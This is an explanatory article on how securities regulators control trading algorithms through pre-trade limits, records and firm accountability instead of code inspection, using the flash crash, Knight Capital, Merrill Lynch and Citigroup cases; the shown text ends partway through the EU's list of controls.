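# How securities regulators oversee trading algorithms they cannot inspect

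## What a trading algorithm is and why regulators rarely inspect one

A trading algorithm is a computer program that determines at least one feature of an order to buy or sell a financial instrument, such as the order's timing, price or size. Pension funds use them to spread a large purchase over a day, and specialist firms use them to trade at high speed for their own profit. Professional trading without one "can be considered an exception nowadays", according to ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026).

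A faulty or dishonest trading program can ruin its owner in minutes or distort prices for everyone else, but securities regulators seldom read the code. They limit the orders a program can send, require tests and records, and hold a named firm responsible for the result. In 2026, brokerage accounts opened to general-purpose AI agents, which use many tools to pursue many kinds of task, so it now matters in practice whether these controls are enough for them too.

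In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees the stock markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures and other derivatives. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body supervised by the SEC, writes and enforces rules for broker-dealers, which are firms registered to trade securities for customers or for themselves. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) is the EU's markets regulator, but in this field it mostly guides the national authorities that supervise firms day to day, such as the Dutch AFM. Britain's regulator is the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), and India's is the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI).

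The problem became public on May 6, 2010, in the "flash crash". According to the joint CFTC and SEC report, quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts at 2:32 p.m. in New York, on an already nervous day. These contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, were worth about $4.1 billion. The company's algorithm aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". The Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points within minutes and then recovered, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40. By December, according to Bloomberg's *SEC may ask B-Ds to watch algorithmic trading* (2010), SEC officials were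 considering limits on trading algorithms and a duty for broker-dealers to monitor their orders, neither of which would require anyone at the SEC to read code.

### The path of an order

Suppose a portfolio manager at an asset management firm decides to buy 500,000 shares of one company for three funds. *Trading Algorithms* (Beason and Wahal, 2020) describes the first steps such an order takes. The firm's order management system combines the three purchases into one block and runs compliance checks, such as whether each fund may hold the share. The block then passes to an execution management system, where a trader picks a broker and one of that broker's algorithms. A rule can already require the asset manager to set a limit on the whole order at this stage, before any program splits it.

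The broker receives the 500,000-share order, called the parent order, and the algorithm divides it into child orders of perhaps a few hundred shares each. The broker may also choose among another firm's algorithms, or set one to trade passively or aggressively. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Rule 606 of Regulation NMS* treats either choice as an exercise of discretion. People at three different firms can therefore make the decisions behind a single child order.

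Before a child order leaves the broker, it goes through pre-trade controls, which are automatic checks on details such as price, size and the client's credit. Regulators rely heavily on this stage, which makes sense because the broker is a licensed firm with something to lose, and the checks work on the order alone, whatever produced it. The US market access rule requires broker-dealers to have such controls. In Europe, ESMA expects limits on the parent order and each child order, and a running total, because an algorithm stuck in a loop could send a thousand small orders that each pass.

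A proprietary trading firm, which trades its own money, may be a member of the exchange and send orders there directly. Other traders use direct electronic access, sending orders under a member firm's trading code. The member is responsible for those orders, and ESMA expects it to run its own controls, separate from the client's, and to keep sole authority over their settings.

The exchange's matching engine pairs buyers with sellers. The exchange can refuse an order, pause trading, or cancel trades afterwards. After the flash crash, exchanges and FINRA cancelled "clearly erroneous" trades, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

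The trade record comes last. European venues make their members flag each algorithmic order with the algorithm that created it and the person responsible, as FinanceFeeds' *MiFID II contains Europe's very draconian approach toward algo trading* describes. The United States has a central database of orders, the Consolidated Audit Trail. Since February 2025 firms no longer have to report the names, addresses and birth years of individual US customers to it, according to FindKnowDo's *House Financial Services Committee Advances Bills to Restructure SEC*. A record lets an investigator trace a strange price back to a firm, though it prevents nothing by itself. People can also disagree about what it shows. After the flash crash, the data vendor Nanex argued that the large seller had never sent orders priced to trade immediately, while the economists Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders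 were market orders, which do trade immediately. Kirilenko and colleagues report both views.

### What counts as algorithmic trading

MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which "a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of orders", with limited or no human intervention. ESMA's *Article 4 Definitions* reproduces the legal text, which gives as examples whether to start an order, its timing, price or quantity, and how to manage it after submission. The definition leaves out systems that only route orders to a venue, confirm them or process completed trades. The *algorithmic trading* entry in the FCA's handbook keeps the same test for Britain.

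ESMA interprets the definition of algorithmic trading broadly. Trading counts as algorithmic if a computer determines anything about an order beyond where to send it, even if a trader must approve every order first. The definition excludes a program that only alerts a trader to an opportunity, provided that no algorithm executes the trade. It also excludes a router that only picks the exchange, but covers one that also changes the size of the order.

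A supervisor can apply this test without looking inside the program, since it concerns what the program determines and not how. The cost is that very different programs end up under one heading. An execution algorithm, at the simple end, carries out a decision that somebody has already made. One standard type aims at the volume-weighted average price, or VWAP, which is the total value of the day's trades divided by the number of shares traded:

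VWAP = Σ(pᵢ × vᵢ) / Σvᵢ

where pᵢ and vᵢ are the price and size of each trade. To come close to that average, the program buys in step with the market's usual rhythm. If a fraction *w* of a normal day's volume falls in a given half-hour, it buys *w* × *Q* of a parent order of *Q* shares in that half-hour. With *w* at 12%, that makes 60,000 of the 500,000 shares. The selling algorithm of the flash crash was simpler still: its target was 0.09 × *V*, where *V* was the market's volume over the previous minute. Anyone can read either rule.

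A machine-learning strategy is another matter. The AFM's *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*, which draws on a 2022 survey of Dutch trading firms, has a worked contrast. The trading instruction is one line long: if the price will be higher a second from now, send a buy order. In the first version, experienced traders write the forecast by hand, for instance "if the price has risen by more than 1% over the past ten seconds, it will keep rising". In the second, a logistic regression makes the forecast from 1,000 features, which are numerical measures of the state of the market. A model of this kind calculates

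P(rise) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀))

where each *x* is a feature, and *b* and each *w* are numbers fitted to past data. The line that sends the order is identical in both versions. What has changed is that a thousand weights, which no person chose, now stand where the traders' rule stood. Many features are also combinations of others. The imbalance between buy and sell orders might enter the model through ten of them, so that even someone with the full list of weights could not readily tell what a change in the imbalance would do.

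At four major Dutch proprietary traders, 80% to 100% of the algorithms for liquid, standardised instruments such as shares and futures relied on machine learning, according to the AFM's *Proprietary traders make large-scale use of machine learning in trading algorithms*. The models forecast prices, and hand-written code limited the algorithms to a short list of actions in response. The AFM found no firm using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which action earns the most reward, though most of the firms thought it promising.

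### Why regulators seldom look inside

Regulators rarely inspect trading algorithms partly because firms keep them secret. A trading firm's code may be its most valuable property. Bloomberg's *House approves bill that makes it harder for SEC to obtain trading* quotes an analysis by a House Republican committee, which warned that a regulator that collected such code would become a target for hackers. The SEC generally obtains source code by subpoena for individual investigations.

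An inspection would also go out of date quickly. The firms in the AFM survey updated their models' weights regularly, which can change how an algorithm behaves. ESMA warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change, one large enough to require new testing, without anyone having tested the result. The AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) points out that a self-learning algorithm can also drift while its code stays the same, because the data or the market has changed.

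The number of algorithms also makes inspection difficult. FOW reports that about 250 firms traded the E-mini in the hour around the flash crash, and one firm may run many algorithms. They are also hard to count. ESMA worries that one firm may treat its trading across many instruments and venues as a single strategy while another claims to have thousands.

A regulator with enough staff, money and legal power could probably overcome these obstacles. Interaction between traders is a harder problem. Someone reading the flash crash algorithm would have noticed immediately that it had no price limit, but could not have known what market conditions it would meet. According to the official findings that FOW reports, high-frequency traders first bought from it, building up a net position of about 3,300 contracts, and then "aggressively" sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44. This kind of trading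 added to the volume that the algorithm used to set its pace. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell, so the crash could happen without any program malfunctioning. *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010) reprints the official report's lesson that interaction between execution programs and trading strategies "can quickly erode liquidity".

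Full access does not solve the problem of learned parameters either. A regulator would have a complete and accurate list of weights but would still know little about why the algorithm bought at 10:14. The AFM considers that question "no longer straightforward" for complex models.

Regulators can inspect most trading algorithms but do not routinely do so. Article 17 of MiFID II lets a national authority demand a description of a firm's algorithmic strategies, either regularly or at any time. A draft of the law would have required every firm to supply one at least once a year, according to the British government study *Regulatory scrutiny of algorithmic trading systems*. In practice, supervisors mostly read documents about algorithms. For the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), officials read ten firms' self-assessments, validation reports and supporting papers,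 requested data and held meetings. Firms are supposed to have the detailed knowledge themselves, and the rules require their compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work. But the FCA found that some firms using third-party algorithms lacked a good technical understanding of how the vendors had developed them.

### Accountability and interpretability

Accountability for behavior and interpretability are easy to confuse, but either can exist without the other. Accountability for behavior means that somebody limits the harm an algorithm can do, traces it to a responsible party, and penalizes or repairs it based on what the algorithm did. Interpretability is the ability to explain why a system acts as it does from its internal workings. The flash crash algorithm was perfectly interpretable, yet it sold about 35,000 contracts into a falling market in thirteen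 minutes. A cap on order size limits what a neural network can do even if nobody understands how it works.

People disagree about how far firms can be held accountable for algorithms that nobody can interpret. The trading firms in the AFM survey held that a regulator should judge any algorithm by its orders, trades and cancellations, however it arrived at them. *AI in Trading* (2026), from the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body for wholesale markets, takes much the same view. It argues that attempts to explain complex models will run into practical limits, and that firms should instead monitor the models' outputs, keep the controls outside the AI and give each model a human owner. The industry would benefit from this lighter duty, but the argument has some force, because one can check afterwards whether a price forecast was accurate even if nobody can say which inputs drove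 it.

The AFM accepts only part of this. When an algorithm seems to have caused disorder, it wants an explanation of the behavior so that it can judge whether the trading was legitimate. ESMA likewise concludes from the rule on compliance staff that algorithms should be explainable. The need for an explanation seems to depend largely on the kind of rule being enforced. A regulator can enforce a maximum order size by looking only at the order. Spoofing is harder to establish because it means placing orders that one intends to cancel, to mislead others about supply or demand, and honest traders also cancel orders routinely. The regulator therefore has to use the pattern of orders as evidence of intent, but if a model learned the pattern by itself, there may be no human intent behind it.

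The FMSB's position also depends on every model having human supervisors and independent controls. The FMSB described wholesale markets that way in February 2026, three months before the retail broker Robinhood opened accounts to AI agents.

It helps to ask what harm each method of oversight limits, whom it holds responsible, what evidence it needs, and what it misses. Kirilenko and colleagues describe one such method, the pause that halted trading in the E-mini during the flash crash. By 2:45:28 the buy orders waiting in the market had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped trading for five seconds to prevent a cascade of stop orders (instructions to trade once the price reaches a set level) from moving the price by more than six index points. Traders could still enter and cancel orders during the pause,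 and prices steadied when trading resumed. The pause limited a chain of automatic sales in one contract, and it held nobody responsible. The only evidence it needed was the exchange's own list of waiting orders, with no information about any algorithm. It missed everything outside that contract, where some individual shares and exchange-traded funds went on falling after the E-mini had begun to recover.

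## Knight Capital in 2012 and the US market access rule

The pause that steadied the E-mini took effect at the exchange, after the orders had arrived, and made no one responsible for them. The main US rule on trading algorithms applies earlier, at the broker. The SEC (2010) adopted it that November as Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, and cited the flash crash as an example of how fast prices could fall. But it had proposed the rule in January, before the crash, and the practice it most wanted to end was "naked" access, in which customers' orders reached an exchange without passing through their broker's checks.

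Every order sent to a US exchange carries the identifying code of a broker-dealer, because only registered broker-dealers can be members. By 2010 many brokers let hedge funds and other clients trade under their codes. The clients' orders usually still passed through the broker's systems, but under "sponsored access" they went straight to the exchange. In the "naked", or unfiltered, version of sponsored access, nobody checked the orders first. The broker was legally responsible for all this trading but might not know it was happening. Some brokers accepted their clients' assurances that suitable controls were in place.

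The SEC gave a worked example of the danger. Suppose a faulty algorithm sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, and nobody notices for two minutes:

1,000 × 120 × 300 × $20 = $720 million

Some commenters on the proposal thought that exchanges should run the checks, since an exchange can treat all its members' orders alike. The SEC welcomed exchange controls as an extra but kept the main responsibility with the broker, which it has described as a gatekeeper to the markets. This makes practical sense because an exchange sees only the orders that reach it, while a broker can add up a client's orders across all exchanges.

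Other commenters wanted the rule to cover only unfiltered access. The SEC applied it to every broker-dealer with market access, including those that trade for themselves or handle ordinary customer orders. It expected these firms' existing controls to largely satisfy the rule, at little extra cost. Knight Capital, which handled ordinary customer orders, soon showed that this expectation was too optimistic.

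### What the rule requires

Under the general duty in paragraph (b), a broker-dealer with market access must have safeguards "reasonably designed" to control the financial, legal and other risks of that access, and it must describe those safeguards in writing. Later paragraphs set a minimum, but the SEC left the details to each firm because a broker for retail customers needs different checks from one that serves high-frequency traders.

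Paragraph (c)(1)(i) deals with credit and capital. The broker sets a credit limit for each customer and a capital limit for its own trading, and its systems must reject any order that would exceed them. The check has to count orders sent as well as trades completed, since a fast program can build up a huge exposure in seconds. Some strategies cancel most of their orders, however, so the SEC lets brokers discount an open order by the likelihood that it will trade. One can write the check like this: a new order worth *v* may pass only if

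E + Σdᵢvᵢ + d × v ≤ L

where *E* is the exposure from completed trades, each *vᵢ* is the value of an order still open, each *d* is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and *L* is the limit. The broker must keep testing whether its discounts are accurate. It may also divide the limit between exchanges. A customer with $1 million of credit and access to five exchanges could have $200,000 on each, but the broker could not then move unused credit from one exchange to another.

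Under paragraph (c)(1)(ii), the broker must block orders whose price or size looks like a mistake, whether in a single order or over a short period. It must also block orders that seem to be duplicates. As an example of a manual error, the SEC described a trader who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but enters 2 shares at $2,000. Duplicates are harder to identify because customers sometimes have good reason to send the same order twice. The SEC advised brokers to set this check according to each customer's type and trading history.

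Paragraph (c)(2) covers legal requirements. Before an order goes out, the broker's systems must check, for instance, that trading in the share is not halted and that the customer may trade it. For a short sale, a sale of shares the seller does not own, they must check that the order is marked as short and that the seller can obtain the shares. Only people and accounts the broker has approved may use the trading systems. The broker's surveillance staff must receive reports of trades immediately, although they can look for manipulation later.

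Paragraph (d) requires the broker to keep all these controls under its "direct and exclusive control". A broker can delegate particular checks only to a customer that is itself a registered broker-dealer and is better placed to perform them. This ended naked access, because orders now had to be checked before they reached the market, and brokers could no longer rely on a client's promise to check them.

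Paragraph (e) requires the firm to review its controls at least once a year. The chief executive must certify annually that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place.

The broker can run these checks without knowing why a program sends an order. It compares the order with the market price, a preset size limit, the customer's credit and a list of legal restrictions. It needs some information about the customer, such as its finances and usual trading patterns, but can get this without seeing any code. Clients had valued direct access partly because it kept their strategies confidential, and the SEC could end unfiltered access without asking them to reveal those strategies.

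### August 1, 2012

Knight Capital Americas was a New Jersey broker-dealer that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. One of its main systems, a router called SMARS, split parent orders from other parts of the firm into child orders and sent these to the market. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, the trouble in 2012 began with a function that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier.

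The function, called Power Peg, used a counter to add up the shares bought or sold as it sent child orders, and it stopped once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the SMARS code and did not retest Power Peg. After that, if Power Peg was activated, it would keep sending orders regardless of how many shares had already traded.

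In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a new program for retail orders at the New York Stock Exchange, due to start on August 1. Its programmers wrote new code for SMARS to replace Power Peg and reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had once activated Power Peg. On July 27 Knight began installing the new code in stages on the eight SMARS servers, but a technician missed one. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. The flag therefore activated the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

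The first warning came at about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, when an internal system began sending emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". SMARS was processing customer orders for pre-market trading at the time. A group of Knight employees received 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and its staff generally did not read them.

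After the market opened, the defective code turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million executions in about 45 minutes. These trades involved 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Another part of Knight's order system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not send this information to SMARS.

Senior staff could see that something was wrong. The trades were collecting in an internal account, the "33 Account", which held positions that Knight's systems could not match to an order. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account but had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. The monitoring screen did not show limits or raise an alarm when the firm exceeded one, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so it was hard to tell where the new ones came from.

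Knight's engineers looked for the fault while the system was still trading. To try to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which caused Power Peg to run on those as well. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. European rules now require a kill function that can cancel all open orders at once.

When the orders stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies that it had never meant to buy, and had sold short about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. In 75 stocks, Knight accounted for over a fifth of the trading, and prices moved by more than 5%. In 37 of those, it accounted for over half the trading, and prices moved by more than 10%. Some investors got worse prices as a result, and others got better ones.

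### Which provision each failure broke

The SEC tied each of Knight's failures to a part of the market access rule, except the short sale errors, which broke older rules.

| What went wrong at Knight | Provision |
|---|---|
| No adequate check on orders as they left SMARS | (c)(1)(ii): block erroneous and duplicate orders |
| No firm-wide capital limit that could stop orders | (c)(1)(i): enforce preset credit and capital limits |
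| No second check of new code, no retest of old code, no use of the warning emails, no plan for incidents | (b): maintain reasonably designed controls and procedures |
| A written description of the controls that omitted important trading desks and systems | (b): document the controls |
| Reviews that did not consider a malfunction in SMARS | (e)(1): review the controls' effectiveness |
| A certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply, rather than that it complied | (e)(2): annual certification by the chief executive |
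| Short sales marked as ordinary sales, with no arrangement to borrow the shares | Rules 200(g) and 203(b) of Regulation SHO |

Knight had controls against erroneous orders in its customer interface, its order management system and its system for filling orders internally, but these all came before SMARS, the router that multiplied the orders. SMARS itself had a 9.5% cap on how far an order's price could stray from the market. The cap did not apply to orders received before the opening and meant for the opening auction, and all 212 orders were of this kind. The SEC therefore insisted on a check immediately before an order leaves the firm.

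A capital limit could have been very effective at Knight. The firm built up $6.65 billion of unwanted positions in 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that pace, the $2 million limit on the 33 Account would have stopped the router after about a second if it had been able to block orders. It would probably have taken longer, since only one server was faulty at first, but even at a tenth of the pace the limit would have taken effect within ten seconds.

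Knight's reviews of its controls were too narrow. Before the rule took effect, its compliance department made an inventory of the controls, confirmed that they worked as intended and concluded that Knight complied. It did not ask what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and sent out automatic price quotes based on it, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it did not consider whether it could block erroneous orders from its other systems.

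The chief executive's certificate did little to prevent the failure. He had not noticed its faulty wording and believed he was certifying full compliance. Eight senior employees who had signed similar statements beneath his believed the same. Signing a certificate establishes who is responsible, but it does not help find a fault that no signatory knows about.

In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million and to hire an independent consultant to review its software development and risk controls. The SEC (2013) said this was its first case under the market access rule. The SEC did not have to show that anyone at Knight meant to disrupt the market. It found the violations "willful", which in securities law means only that a firm knew what it was doing, whether or not it knew that it was breaking a rule. The penalty went to the Treasury, so the settlement did nothing for the investors who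 had received worse prices. It also did not penalize any individual. Knight's trading loss was about 38 times as large as the fine and was probably the stronger warning to other firms.

### Would reading the code have helped?

Knight is a good test of whether inspection prevents failures, because the firm owned the router and could read all of its code at any time.

An outside inspector would most likely have asked to see the new code, which worked correctly on the seven servers that had it. To find the fault by reading code, someone would have had to examine the eighth server, notice that Power Peg was still there, realize that Knight had reused its flag, and work out what moving the counter had done seven years before. Automatically comparing the files on the eight servers would have been much easier and required no understanding of trading. The SEC suggested an even simpler measure, a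 written procedure for having the installation double-checked.

A code review would have had a better chance of catching the problem in 2005, when Knight changed the counter. An engineer might have seen that the change disabled Power Peg's means of stopping, and the SEC thought that a retest could have revealed this. This is a good reason for firms to review and test their own software, as European rules require in some detail, but a much weaker reason for regulators to do so. A regulator would have had to pick out this one change, to a function nobody was using, from all the changes Knight made to its systems.

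The events of August 1 also show that access to code can be of little help in an emergency. Knight's engineers had the code, the servers and millions of wrong orders to examine, but their attempted repair made the problem worse.

A check on the router's output would have worked without any diagnosis. One of the controls that the SEC found missing was a comparison between the orders entering SMARS and those leaving it. For a parent order of *Q* shares, such a control could require that

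shares already traded + shares in open child orders ≤ Q

and block any child order that would break this condition. It would have stopped Power Peg, along with any other fault that made the router trade too much, including faults that nobody had thought of. It would have to run outside the router, though, and receive reliable reports of completed trades. It would also do nothing about an algorithm that trades the right amount in a harmful way. The selling program in the flash crash stayed within its 75,000 contracts and would have passed.

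### Merrill Lynch and the meaning of "reasonably designed"

Because each broker chooses its own limits, a firm could have every control on the list and set them so loosely that they never stopped anything. Merrill Lynch came close to doing this. SEC Actions' *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges* describes four automatic checks on the firm's orders, for size, value, price and duplication, each of which could stop an order outright. But for most orders from the desk that traded shares for institutions, the checks blocked only those above $250 million in value, or above 5 million to 25 million shares.

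The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) reports that Merrill allowed orders of up to 5 million shares in a company that traded about 79,000 shares a day, so a single order could be 63 times the normal daily volume. After the SEC began investigating, Merrill cut some limits from 25 million shares to 50,000.

The SEC counted at least 15 market disruptions caused by Merrill's orders between late 2012 and mid-2014. In September 2012 a trader received a customer's order for 200,000 shares of Tyco, to be traded over the day, and mistakenly sent it all for immediate execution. The price rose 4% in less than two seconds. In April 2013 someone used the wrong algorithm to sell 381,020 shares of Qualys, and the price fell by 99% almost as quickly.

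*Six Exchanges Collectively Fine Merrill Lynch $3 Million* (Bats, NYSE and Nasdaq, 2016) describes the best-documented case, which involved shares of Anadarko Petroleum. On May 17, 2013, less than a minute before the market closed, a Merrill trader entered an order to sell 400,000 shares at whatever price was available. The trader then worried that part of the order was stuck in the firm's systems and entered another for 150,000, this time using an algorithm set to trade aggressively. Anadarko's share price fell from $90.24 to $0.01 in the last second of trading. The exchanges later cancelled every trade at or below $87.56.

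These orders were all far below 5 million shares. A limit of 50,000 would have blocked each of them, but it might also have blocked the Tyco order the customer intended, which was reasonable when spread over a day. A size limit works better if it also applies to the child orders or takes account of how quickly the shares will trade. Scaling the limit to a stock's normal volume also helps, but it is not always enough. The first Anadarko order was only about 12% of an average day's trading, and the damage came from selling so much in the final seconds. The exchanges objected that Merrill had set such high limits without other checks to make up for them, and that some desks had failed to introduce a price check by the rule's deadline of July 2011.

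According to SEC Actions, Merrill periodically reviewed its controls and concluded that they were functioning as expected. They would indeed have blocked an order for 30 million shares. But as at Knight, the reviewers confirmed that the controls worked without asking whether they would stop a plausible mistake. Between July 2011 and October 2014, Merrill filed more than 200 petitions with the exchanges over clearly erroneous trades, which gave it plenty of evidence that they would not.

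Merrill paid $12.5 million to the SEC, the largest penalty under the rule at the time, and another $3 million to the exchanges, on whose behalf FINRA had brought cases. It did not admit or deny the findings. The SEC fined Merrill slightly more than it had fined Knight even though no single Merrill error was nearly as costly, and Robert Cohen, an enforcement official, stressed that the firm had ignored "multiple red flags".

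The case makes it fairly clear that a "reasonably designed" limit is one low enough to stop the kinds of mistake a firm can expect to make. An examiner can test this by comparing the limit with a stock's daily volume and the firm's past errors, without knowing anything about the algorithms. But the flexible standard can delay enforcement. The SEC does not approve limits in advance, and it penalized Merrill in September 2016 for limits that were in place by July 2011. That delay is hard to excuse, because an examiner could have spotted a limit of 63 days' trading much earlier by looking at the settings.

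### The rule in 2026

In June 2026, the SEC proposed amending the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5) as part of a plan to abolish Rule 611. Rule 611 is meant to prevent an exchange or other trading venue from executing an order at a worse price than another venue is displaying. The proposal, *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026), would also reword other rules that refer to Rule 611. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation NMS Requirements* (2026) lists Rule 15c3-5 among these conforming amendments.

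The market access rule refers to Rule 611 in an exception for routing brokers, which exchanges use to forward orders to another exchange with a better price. These orders have already passed one broker's controls, so the SEC excused routing brokers from repeating most of them when they forward an order only to comply with Rule 611. Routing brokers must still block erroneous and duplicate orders. Without Rule 611, the exception would lose its original purpose. Some of the legal checks under paragraph (c)(2) would also become unnecessary, because brokers now have to verify certain conditions before marking an order as exempt from Rule 611. The limits on credit, capital, price and size do not depend on Rule 611.

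The comment period on the proposal closed on August 17, and the proposal was still pending in late October. Gayed (2026), in *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges*, reports that a senior SEC official said in October that Rule 611 would likely end in the first quarter of 2027. Lyudvig (2026), in *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms*, also expected changes no earlier than early 2027.

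Enforcement may matter more to the rule's future than this amendment. In *SEC's History Undercuts Its 'Back To Basics' Rationale*, the lawyer Gerald Hodgkins argues that the SEC now gives fraud priority over technical violations and that its enforcement activity has fallen drastically as a result. He is writing about enforcement in general, but such a policy could easily neglect a preventive rule like the market access rule. The SEC accused neither Knight nor Merrill of fraud. A firm in Knight's position has a strong reason to maintain its controls even if enforcement weakens, because it bears the loss itself. Merrill had less to fear from its mistakes because exchanges could cancel the worst trades afterwards, so the threat of a penalty matters more for a firm like that.

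## Citigroup's mistaken order in 2022 and the limits that orders must pass

On May 2, 2022, a Citigroup trader in London made a typing error that set off a flash crash in Nordic shares. Merrill Lynch could rely on exchanges to cancel its worst trades, but Nasdaq Stockholm, where this crash began, saw no need to reverse the trades, as Fortune (2022) reported. Citigroup lost $48 million. European law already required firms to put specific limits on their orders. Citigroup had many such limits, and several of them worked, but it lacked the most important one.

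### From $58 million to $444 billion

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) to Citigroup Global Markets Limited, the group's London trading firm, gives a minute-by-minute account. That morning, a public holiday in Britain, a client asked to sell 24,800 futures contracts on the MSCI World Index, which tracks shares worldwide. Buying them would expose Citigroup to losses if those shares fell. To offset part of that risk, a trader set out to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. A spreadsheet tool for building such baskets was unavailable, so the trader used the desk's order management system, PTE, directly.

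PTE had one box for a basket's value in dollars and another for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the basket came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks in 13 countries.

The trader then checked the basket's value, but the field he or she looked at was wrong. That field should have shown the number of units multiplied by the previous day's index price. The data feed for that price was down, so PTE multiplied by −1 instead and displayed −58,000,000. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total, but the trader looked only at this one, which showed the expected number.

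At 8:56 a.m. a pop-up window listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA)'s *Final Notice* (2024) attributes 65 warnings to hard blocks, which stop an order and which a trader cannot override, and 646 to soft blocks, which a trader can override. The PRA is the part of the Bank of England that supervises the safety of banks and the largest investment firms. One soft block was a $100 million limit on the whole basket, but its warning was at the bottom of the list and, because of the missing data, stated only that the total could not be found. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without scrolling down. A second window gave the correct total for what remained of the basket, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

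The orders went to a VWAP algorithm, set to trade them over the rest of the day.

| What happened to the basket | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks in PTE stopped | 58 | $248 billion |
| The algorithmic trading system rejected | 7 | $7 billion |
| The VWAP algorithm received | 284 | $189 billion |
| Further controls suspended during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
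| Remained active until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

By the time the trader cancelled everything at 9:10:30, the algorithm had sold shares worth $1.4 billion, about 24 times the intended amount. The algorithm worked as Citigroup expected, and an inspector reading its code would have found nothing wrong. Its slow schedule limited the damage, since it sold less than 1% of the $189 billion order in those 14 minutes.

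An index of European shares outside Britain fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes. The Nordic markets fell further, by about 6.5% in Denmark, 7% in Finland and 8% in Sweden, in an episode that lasted around seven minutes (Nasdaq Stockholm, 2024). Nasdaq's Nordic exchanges handled €378 million of trades in eight minutes, roughly five times the average, according to BloombergQuint's *Citi's Painful Flash Crash Highlights Risks From Algo Trades*.

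### The missing limit and the fines

The FCA considered the main failing to be that PTE in London had no hard block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had introduced such a block in May 2013, and by 2022 it was set at $4 billion. The same limit in London would have cancelled the entire basket.

A hard block based on each stock's normal trading volume would also have stopped every order. Citigroup had such a block, set at 95% of average daily volume, for orders that went straight to the market but not for those that went through its algorithms. It added both blocks in London within 11 days of the crash.

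The gap determined the size of the FCA's fine. The regulator started from the £480.8 million of revenue that the desks using PTE had earned since May 2013, when New York got its block. It took 15% of this for the seriousness of the breach, cut the result by 45% after weighing mitigating and aggravating factors, and gave a 30% discount for settling:

£480.8 million × 0.15 × 0.55 × 0.70 = £27.77 million

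Citigroup therefore paid in proportion to what it had earned while the limit was missing. The PRA fined the same firm another £33.88 million for wider failings between April 2018 and May 2022. BaFin, the German financial regulator, fined the group's German subsidiary €12.975 million (*Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG*, 2024). It held the subsidiary responsible even though the subsidiary had outsourced the monitoring of its algorithmic trading to London, according to the press release reprinted in Markets Media's *German Regulator Fines Citi for 'Fat Finger' Trades* (2024). Nasdaq Stockholm added a fine of 6 million Swedish kronor.

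The British regulators based their cases on control settings, alerts and order records. They needed to know what the algorithm did with the basket, but not how its code worked.

The regulators' supervision before the crash was less impressive. The PRA criticized Citigroup's controls repeatedly from 2018 onward. In August 2020 it wrote to trading firms about the importance of hard and soft blocks on large trades and asked each firm to assess itself. Citigroup replied in March 2021, admitting weaknesses on all 11 of the PRA's points and listing 59 remedial actions. More than a year later, its London desk still had no hard block on baskets. The PRA had found the right kind of weakness without reading any code, but it did not get Citigroup to add this block before the crash.

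### The five controls in European law

The US market access rule leaves firms to work out most of their checks. Europe's rules are more specific. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, sets out how firms must organize and control algorithmic trading, and Britain kept a version of it after leaving the EU. Article 15 requires five pre-trade controls. For an order to trade *q* shares at price *p*, when the current market price is *r*, the first three are

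|p − r| / r ≤ c (price collar)

p × q ≤ V (maximum value)

q ≤ N (maximum volume)

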